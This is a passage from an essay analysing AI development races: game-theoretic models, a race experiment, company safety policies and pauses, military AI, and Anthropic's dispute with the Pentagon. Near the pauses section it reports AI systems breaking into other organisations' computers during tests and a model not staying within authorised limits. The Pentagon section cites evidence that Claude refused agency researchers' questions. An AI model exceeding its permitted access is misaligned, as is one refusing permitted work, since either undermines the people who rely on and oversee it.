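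When the prize is distant, the income from each round matters more than winning. Safe behaviour then usually spreads by itself, and developers may even be too cautious for their collective good if the risk of a setback is low. In a short race, adding competitors eliminates the range of conditions in which safety prevails by itself, because a larger group is more likely to include a developer who cuts corners and wins.

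### When waiting stops paying

Economists who study investment usually expect people to delay a risky, irreversible decision because they can learn more by waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this expectation fails when two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. Waiting gives a state more time for safety research, but if its rival deploys first, the state loses the prize and still suffers any disaster the rival causes.

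In an invented example, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a disaster would reduce each state's payoff by 100, and deploying the AI would reduce a state's payoff by 4. The first state to deploy gets the AI's whole value, *V*, if the AI is safe. It can therefore expect 0.8*V* − 20 − 4, while the other state can expect −20. Both states face the expected loss of 20, so being first is better whenever *V* is above 5. But the first state can expect a net gain only when *V* is above 30.

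Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". A state there deploys an AI that it expects to do it more harm than good, because it expects to be even worse off if its rival deploys first. If the harm from a disaster were 300 instead of 100, the lower limit would still be 5, but the upper limit would rise to 80. The greater danger would widen the range in which the states act against their own interests, without deterring either of them. A planner who counted both states' losses would not deploy at any value below 55, even if the harm were still 100.

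Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account, because a state can keep the peace by not striking first. The losses then do not cancel, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The problem gets worse when a state thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it gives its own AI an 80 per cent chance of being safe but its rival's only 70 per cent, it expects to lose 30 by letting the rival go first and 20 by going first itself. It would then rather deploy even if its AI were worth nothing. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Schmachtenberger used it to explain why developers who worried about safety joined the race. In this version of the model, a bigger disaster gives a state more reason to hurry, as long as it thinks its rival is less careful.

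The argument compares only being first with being second, and overlooks the outcome in which neither state deploys. If *V* is 20, deploying first is worth −8, being second is worth −20, and no deployment is worth 0. If both states hurry and each is equally likely to be first, each has an expected payoff of −14. These payoffs make the race a stag hunt, so a state that trusts its rival to wait should wait too.

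Abraham and colleagues found that high risks could support cooperation. Tan replies that they model the decision to enter a race, whereas his model begins with the race already under way. The difference is real, but starting there means Tan assumes the rival will not wait. His model does show that once rivals have lost trust in each other, the size of the shared disaster alone will not make either of them stop.

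### A safety threshold that rises

Time plays a larger part in the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper examines when two firms that care only about profit would choose pacing, which means developing more slowly than they could so that safety measures keep up.

Each firm can set its speed at any moment to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet, and it can grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently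 ends both firms' profits.

The danger comes from how far the frontier is above the threshold, so even during a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. When both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. When both pace along the threshold, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but without danger.

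Take the simplest case, a constant hazard *λ* whenever the frontier is above the threshold. By racing together, the firms gain (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in growth and accept the hazard *λ*. Joint pacing is therefore better for both when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Now suppose that one firm expects the other to race whatever happens. If it is level or behind, slowing down does nothing for safety, because its rival sets the frontier. If it is ahead, it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up, and avoid the hazard for that long. But it gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of its own growth, and the rival does not slow down in return. Slowing pays only when

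*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*.

The two limits divide races into three regimes. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the threshold rises at half of full speed:

- With a hazard below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the growing one. These results assume that firms consider only their current positions and the threshold. Firms that also remember the past can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the arrangement. If the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, this threat works if and only if joint pacing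 is worth at least as much as racing.

### Where the trap lies

The trap occurs in the middle regime, where both firms would earn more by pacing together than by racing, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race. With an effective hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm for every unit of its initial profit rate, and joint racing about 0.345. A firm with a small lead that slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then races again, gets about 0.340, slightly less than if it had kept racing.

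This is the weak form of the trap, which a believable promise can end. The middle regime has width (1 − *g*)*β* and exists because a firm that slows down is spared some of the damage that its rival's progress would do to its profits only if the rival slows down too. If rivals did not hurt each other, *β* would be 0 and the regime would shrink to a single point.

In the lowest regime, both firms earn more by racing, even after allowing for the chance that a disaster puts them out of business, so the race is not a trap for them. It can still be bad for everyone else, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. They note that firms would pace more readily if they also took account of the harm to society.

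Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, as do a higher hazard and more patient firms. In the example, the hazard is a constant 0.3, and only racing survives if the threshold rises at half of full speed. If the threshold rose at nine-tenths of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, both below the hazard, and only pacing would survive. More safety research reduces the danger of a race already in progress, and it can also give firms a reason to stop racing, because they have less to gain by running ahead.

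Whether firms pace also depends on how far the frontier already is above the threshold. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while a firm that is behind races to catch up, and then they pace together. But if the frontier is far above the threshold, waiting means a long period of danger and lost growth. Beyond a certain distance above it, the leader keeps racing even in this equilibrium, so firms that delay may lose the chance to pace.

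### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Companies often have stronger models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its new model. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for the length of the delay before its rival reacts. If both firms race from then on, the rival can never catch up.

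Pacing fails with any delay when the effective hazard is in the lowest regime, and survives any delay when the hazard is high enough. In between, it survives if the delay is short enough, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper limit. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable delay by the paper's formulas is about 0.61 of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With a longer delay, the profit from a secret lead outweighs the punishment that follows. Firms can therefore benefit from letting an outsider inspect their unreleased models, because each then has less to fear from the other.

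### How much faster do three laboratories race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to research into stronger AI. If any of them causes a catastrophe, defined as a severe failure or a loss of control over AI, all three lose their stakes.

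Two forces make the laboratories hurry. One is the contest for a commercial prize, in which a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The other is the hazard externality. A laboratory's speed endangers all three stakes, but it cares only about its own, so it counts a third of the expected loss. Gan compares racing with a common rule, which sets a single research share for all three laboratories so as to maximise their joint payoff. Removing the two forces separately shows how they combine:

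| Forces at work | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Contest only | 3.1 per cent | about 37 months | 33 per cent |
| Externality only | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91 per cent of the gap. If the externality is removed first, so that laboratories count all the damage, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent, but no single figure is correct because the two forces multiply each other. For example, a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the damage will accept the same danger for a third of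 the reward.

The common rule is so strict that it leaves almost no computing power for research into stronger AI. Progress continues largely because total computing power in the model doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, it would allow 7.7 per cent of computing power to go to this research, and the risk would fall only to 47 per cent.

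One laboratory can achieve much less alone. If it adopts the common rule's share of 0.06 per cent, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Rivals may even respond to slight restraint by speeding up when the prize is small compared with the value a laboratory keeps if it loses.

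The risk also depends on the number of laboratories. Two laboratories would devote 11 per cent of their computing power to research and run a 53 per cent risk, while four or five would devote the maximum of 95 per cent and run an 81 per cent risk. These figures assume that adding a laboratory does not by itself add danger. If it does, each laboratory may do less research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

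Requiring more safety work lowers the risk but leaves it high. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because racing laboratories would put all the rest into stronger AI. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model either, because it sets no limit on speed.

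These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while the 69 months are a result of the calculation. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so, so the contest's large role partly follows from that assumption. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest accounts for an average of 44 per cent of the gap, down from 65 per cent.

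The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes laboratories settle on a research share of 50 per cent. A short period concentrates the danger in fewer months, so extra speed avoids more of it, and a laboratory would do better choosing a research share at one of the extremes. If the contest keeps its original strength, the laboratories race at the maximum.

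The calibration also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because the other forces then push laboratories past 50 per cent without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a lower probability than that, 5 to 10 per cent. The surveys do not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which would probably bring higher answers. Still, anyone who thinks the danger is that low cannot use the model to conclude that the commercial prize is the main reason for haste.

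### Why the models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger encourages restraint, as Roussel's group did, while Tan finds that it does not. They disagree because they assume different things about what holding back achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can keep everyone safe for a while, since its rival needs time to catch up. In Tan's model, both states can deploy now, so neither can prevent a disaster by waiting if the other deploys. The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader takes no precautions when its lead is zero. A developer that is well ahead can choose to be safe even if nobody else cooperates, but developers that are level have that choice only if an agreement or an outside authority provides it.

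Information raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose their level of safety once and news about capabilities can only change how hard they compete. It makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm can respond to what it sees, and the prospect of that response discourages its rivals from cheating. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but thinks a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system in desperation. An inspector might avoid some of this danger by reporting only whether each developer has kept to an agreed pace, and not how capable its models are.

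Gan considers a more radical form of openness, where every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. This removes leads, which inspection only makes visible. With no lead to gain, and with each laboratory's research raising a hazard that all of them share in full, they slow to the pace of the common rule. But in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish also helps foreign rivals outside the arrangement.

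The models agree more closely about the effect of the number of competitors. In every model that lets this number vary, more competitors mean more danger, apart from the exception that Armstrong and colleagues found. Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms, so their finding that self-interest can sustain pacing may not carry over to an industry with five or six.

The models all deal with accidents and loss of control, and none includes a party that uses its AI to attack another. They therefore apply to AI weapons mainly where haste makes a weapon unreliable or hard to control. The models also include only the racers' payoffs, leaving out bystanders who would suffer in a disaster and customers who would benefit from better products.

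The case for slowing down also depends on safety knowledge growing in the time gained. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold keeps rising no matter how slowly the firms go, and Tan assumes that every extra month of research makes deployment safer. Gan calculates that without such growth, a slower takeoff would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and even laboratories under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

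## Whether AI developers behave as the argument predicts

Schmachtenberger's first premise is that rivals copy a harmful move once it gives one of them an advantage. The formal models assume that developers behave similarly, but real people may not. Evidence on this comes from a recent experiment that put volunteers into a simplified AI race, and from the public record of what the leading AI companies promised and then did.

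### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of strangers to act as companies racing for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and analysed the choices of 338. The players were in their late twenties on average, and 44 per cent were South African.

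In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see each other's choice. Safe moves a company forward one step, and Unsafe moves it one and a half. Each round also pays a small income, in units worth 2 pence:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| This player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| This player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever has gone further wins 100 units, or £2, and players who tie get 50 units each.

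A player who wins or ties after choosing Unsafe in any round may suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time in all three groups. The table shows how often they did so from the second round on, and what each player could expect to earn in a nine-round game if both always made the same choice:

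| Maximum risk | Share of Unsafe choices | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 64 per cent | 59 | 61 |
| 60 per cent | 56 per cent | 59 | 27 |
| 90 per cent | 56 per cent | 59 | 7 |

In the 10 per cent group the game is not a multipolar trap, because two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe. In the other groups two players earn far more if both always choose Safe, but either can gain by choosing Unsafe once. If both choose Safe in all nine rounds, they share the prize and each earns 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent group, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so it raises the player's expected earnings to about 99. The rival then has to choose Unsafe as well to draw level, which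 increases the danger for both.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how they played. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model had predicted. That group chose Unsafe more often, but 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

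In the clearest result, players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival had 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise an even chance to about 65 per cent. But the figure was only 1.3 in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more cautious than others throughout. If the rival's move had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least that strong about 6 times in 100. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

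The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern. In the simplest analysis, which does not separate these situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though that may also be chance.

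Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they call the findings exploratory.

### From players to companies

The experiment supports part of the first premise, since people seem to respond to a rival's risks by taking risks themselves. But it also suggests that if players copy each other, a rival's safe move makes another safe move more likely, which the premise leaves out.

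The experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because every player had a rival and nobody played the same game alone for comparison. It also doesn't test whether people ignore harm to others, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas the danger in the formal models comes largely from harm that falls on everybody.

Companies also differ from volunteers playing for £2. The volunteers could not talk to each other, sign an agreement or earn a reputation, and no court or government could punish them. A company's lawyers, and the risk that its safety staff will resign, probably make it more careful than a volunteer, but it also has investors who expect it to win.

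A company's conduct is harder to interpret because the same action can have different motives. A company may take a risk because it fears its rivals will get ahead, or because it wants to win and would take the risk even if they held back. It may take a precaution because it fears lawsuits or new laws. Schmachtenberger's account of firms that have no choice fits only the fear of rivals, although companies that want to win can trap each other too.

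### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

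The company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It now lists the measures it will take regardless of its rivals separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to the second list on its own. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

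Some promises to delay remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company promises to hold such a model back in two situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
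- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where a multipolar trap would do the most damage. For any case the promises don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

This is good evidence that the first premise influences real decisions, because a company known for its concern about safety gave almost the same reasoning. But Anthropic was preparing for a careless rival that might appear, and it admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen".

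Anthropic's stated reason for the change was competitive pressure. A company that simply wanted to win would also be glad to drop a promise that might force it to stop, but it would have less reason to promise a delay while ahead. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed a *lack* of effective regulation as well as greater competition, so fear of regulation does not explain the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

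OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 it said it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may have changed.

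Each such clause is reasonable on its own, since one company's precautions achieve less once an equally dangerous system is on sale elsewhere. But if every leading developer has such a clause, a single careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their precautions.

### Pauses after accidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). A few days later it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

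In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and other work with its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against a crude version of the argument, in which no competitor ever stops. They are weaker evidence against the first premise, which concerns moves that bring an advantage. A system that ignores its limits may not bring one, because customers will hesitate to buy it and people it harms may sue. Fear of lawsuits and new laws could therefore explain the pauses even if OpenAI cared only about winning, though a sincere fear of what the models might do could also explain them.

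Competitive pressure might explain why the August pause was so short, but OpenAI may also have fixed what it set out to fix. A better test would be a case where a company took a costly precaution without an accident prompting it, while its rivals carried on.

### A call to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

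Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

AI developers can say they support regulation without giving up much. Such statements change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, though they can build trust in a stag hunt. Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A company that wants to win might well welcome rules that newcomers would struggle to meet. But that motive explains support for regulation better than it explains a company slowing itself down.

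### A delay without an accident

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had slowed down, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) contains the passage. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its makers' intentions), and that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

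Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Google seems to have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

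Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and will decide when the delay ends. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the essay appeared, and it had released two new models earlier in November. But the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger accepts that there was probably some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

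If the delay is real, competitive pressure did not stop the company from pausing alone, nine months after it refused in February to promise that it would. Such pressure may restrict what companies promise more than what they do, at least when the delay is a few weeks.

Anthropic's wish to win could explain part of the delay, because it would lose its lead if someone stole the model. That motive is a weaker explanation for the transfer of senior staff to safety projects. Fear of regulation seems an unlikely motive for an essay that calls for regulation, though a company may hope to influence rules it expects anyway.

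The essay does contain a clearer sign of competitive pressure. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, while Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. One would expect this gap from a developer that thinks a longer wait is right but will accept it only if its rivals have to wait too. However, Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment, so the company may just be starting small.

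### Racing and restraint in one company

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which Amodei answered a list of complaints from a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's list included:

- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power
- heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research
- the abandoned commitment to pause
- a draft bill that would override parts of state law
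- the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"

Amodei replied by citing decisions that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage. The company had delayed a powerful model called Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China and supported a Californian AI safety law. In October he said that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

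Both lists may be accurate. A company that believed it had to lead in order to make AI safe would spend heavily on speed and also give up some of its lead for safety. Thezvi thinks Anthropic gave up a good deal in most of Amodei's examples, but that other considerations forced it to act in several of them. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company chose to act or was forced to, so they can infer little about its motives from a list of good or bad acts.

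If the remark about second place is true, developers who want safety have a reason to race. Amodei seems to doubt the remark. In the second essay he defends a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competition leads others to follow. He asks new recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei admits a company can pursue this strategy from second place or from a tie for first. Thezvi also objects that the strategy encourages rivals to race for capability as well as for good practices, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

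Customers can reward safety too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model and several firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, and an agency whose chatbot makes fewer can take business from the others. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may still spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

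Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes. The agencies are careful because an accident costs them money and they survive to learn from it. A developer has much less reason to prevent harm that would fall mostly on strangers, or that would leave no customers to switch to a competitor. Competition can therefore make chatbots more reliable and the most dangerous systems less safe.

### Is the race partly a story?

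Some researchers think that talk of a race is part of the problem. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of a race could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners, even if no race was under way. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence did not support the common picture of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and that belief in such a race might bring one about.

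The objection is weak for the race between companies, which sell competing products, hire each other's staff and watch each other's releases. Amodei describes a close contest, with leads lasting only a few months. The objection is stronger for states, because outsiders have to infer what a government wants. The pace of Chinese progress does not prove Ó hÉigeartaigh right or wrong. Chinese companies can build strong models for ordinary commercial reasons, without a national plan to reach superintelligence first, and a country short of advanced chips might progress slowly even while racing as fast as it could.

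The usual reply is that believing there is a race has the same effects as a real race, as the stag hunt illustrates. Anthropic's policy is an example from business, since the company gave up a commitment because of a rival that did not yet exist.

Better information may be enough to stop a race based on a mistaken belief, and people who repeat that belief without checking it make the problem worse. Some of them also benefit from repeating it, because a company that wants to avoid regulation can always say that China will not wait.

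Amodei himself estimates that American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of that lead. Fear of China might justify refusing a year-long pause, but it seems a poor reason for American companies to refuse such a short one, because over six weeks they have more to fear from each other.

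## How a race for AI weapons could lead to catastrophe

Unlike companies, which compete mainly for customers, armed forces compete for the means to defeat each other. Rival states have raced to build battleships, bombers and missiles, with results ranging from wasted money to world war. To end in catastrophe, a race to build AI weapons would have to do more harm than those races did. That could happen if armed forces used weapons they had not properly tested, or let machines decide too quickly for anyone to intervene. It could also happen if they made a nuclear-armed rival fear a surprise attack that would disarm it, or developed cheap weapons that other people then got hold of.

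### Four kinds of AI weapon

Noah Tan, a writer on military technology, complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition includes the ship's guns that navies have had since the 1980s, which fire at incoming missiles by themselves, but not a drone that flies itself to a target area and waits for a person to approve the strike. The main danger of autonomous weapons is that they attack the wrong thing, and that every unit running the same software makes the same mistake.

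AI can also advise commanders by sorting intelligence, proposing targets or drafting plans. A person still makes the decision, but may have little real control over it. An officer who receives 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each. If the advice is biased towards escalation, the officer may lack the time or information to notice.

In cyber operations, AI finds and exploits flaws in an enemy's computers. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that armed forces will probably adopt AI fastest, and most dangerously, in this area because attackers do not have to wait for physical supplies. A cyberattack can spread far beyond its target, and the victim may be unable to tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing to cause damage.

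The last kind is AI involved in nuclear command. It might only interpret radar and satellite warnings, or plan strikes for a president to choose from, without controlling a launch. Even so, a single mistake could cause a catastrophe, whereas a drone that picks the wrong target usually kills a few people.

### What the United States, China and Russia are building

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The command is still a proposal, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president could create it without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Congress might have to approve some of its purchasing powers. An existing office can already recommend how the services should spend on autonomy. The day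 after Hegseth's memo, the army's acting head ordered faster delivery, by the 2028 fiscal year, of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems, artillery, rockets and missiles. Two months later, the project's leaders set near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

These are plans, and they use the term "autonomous" broadly enough to include boats that deliver supplies. American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most weapons that would choose their own targets, but the deputy secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

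China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, though a parade is poor evidence of what an army can use in battle. In 2018 China told a United Nations expert group that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. One of its criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon after starting it.

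Russia has more recent experience, because it uses attack drones every day in Ukraine. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that one Russian model, the V2U, could use AI to find and choose targets. Ukraine is a party to the war, and outsiders can seldom check how often a drone chose its own target. Russia tells the United Nations that people should keep control of such weapons, but that each state should decide how.

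So none of the three governments promises that a person will approve every attack. They are more cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Their statement is not a treaty, does not include Russia, and leaves the United States and China free to use AI in the warning systems that inform the decision.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

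Armed forces buy much of their AI from companies, which can refuse to support some uses. Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a $200 million contract when they publicly disagreed in February 2026. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from military contracts.

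Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The government replied that Anthropic's restrictions might disable military systems during an operation, and that private companies should not constrain the military.

Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that he had acted unlawfully under the first. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld his decision under the second, by two votes to one, as reported in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the first law applies only to a supplier with a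 bad motive, which neither court thought Anthropic had. The second, as the majority read it, requires only a reasonable fear of harm. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

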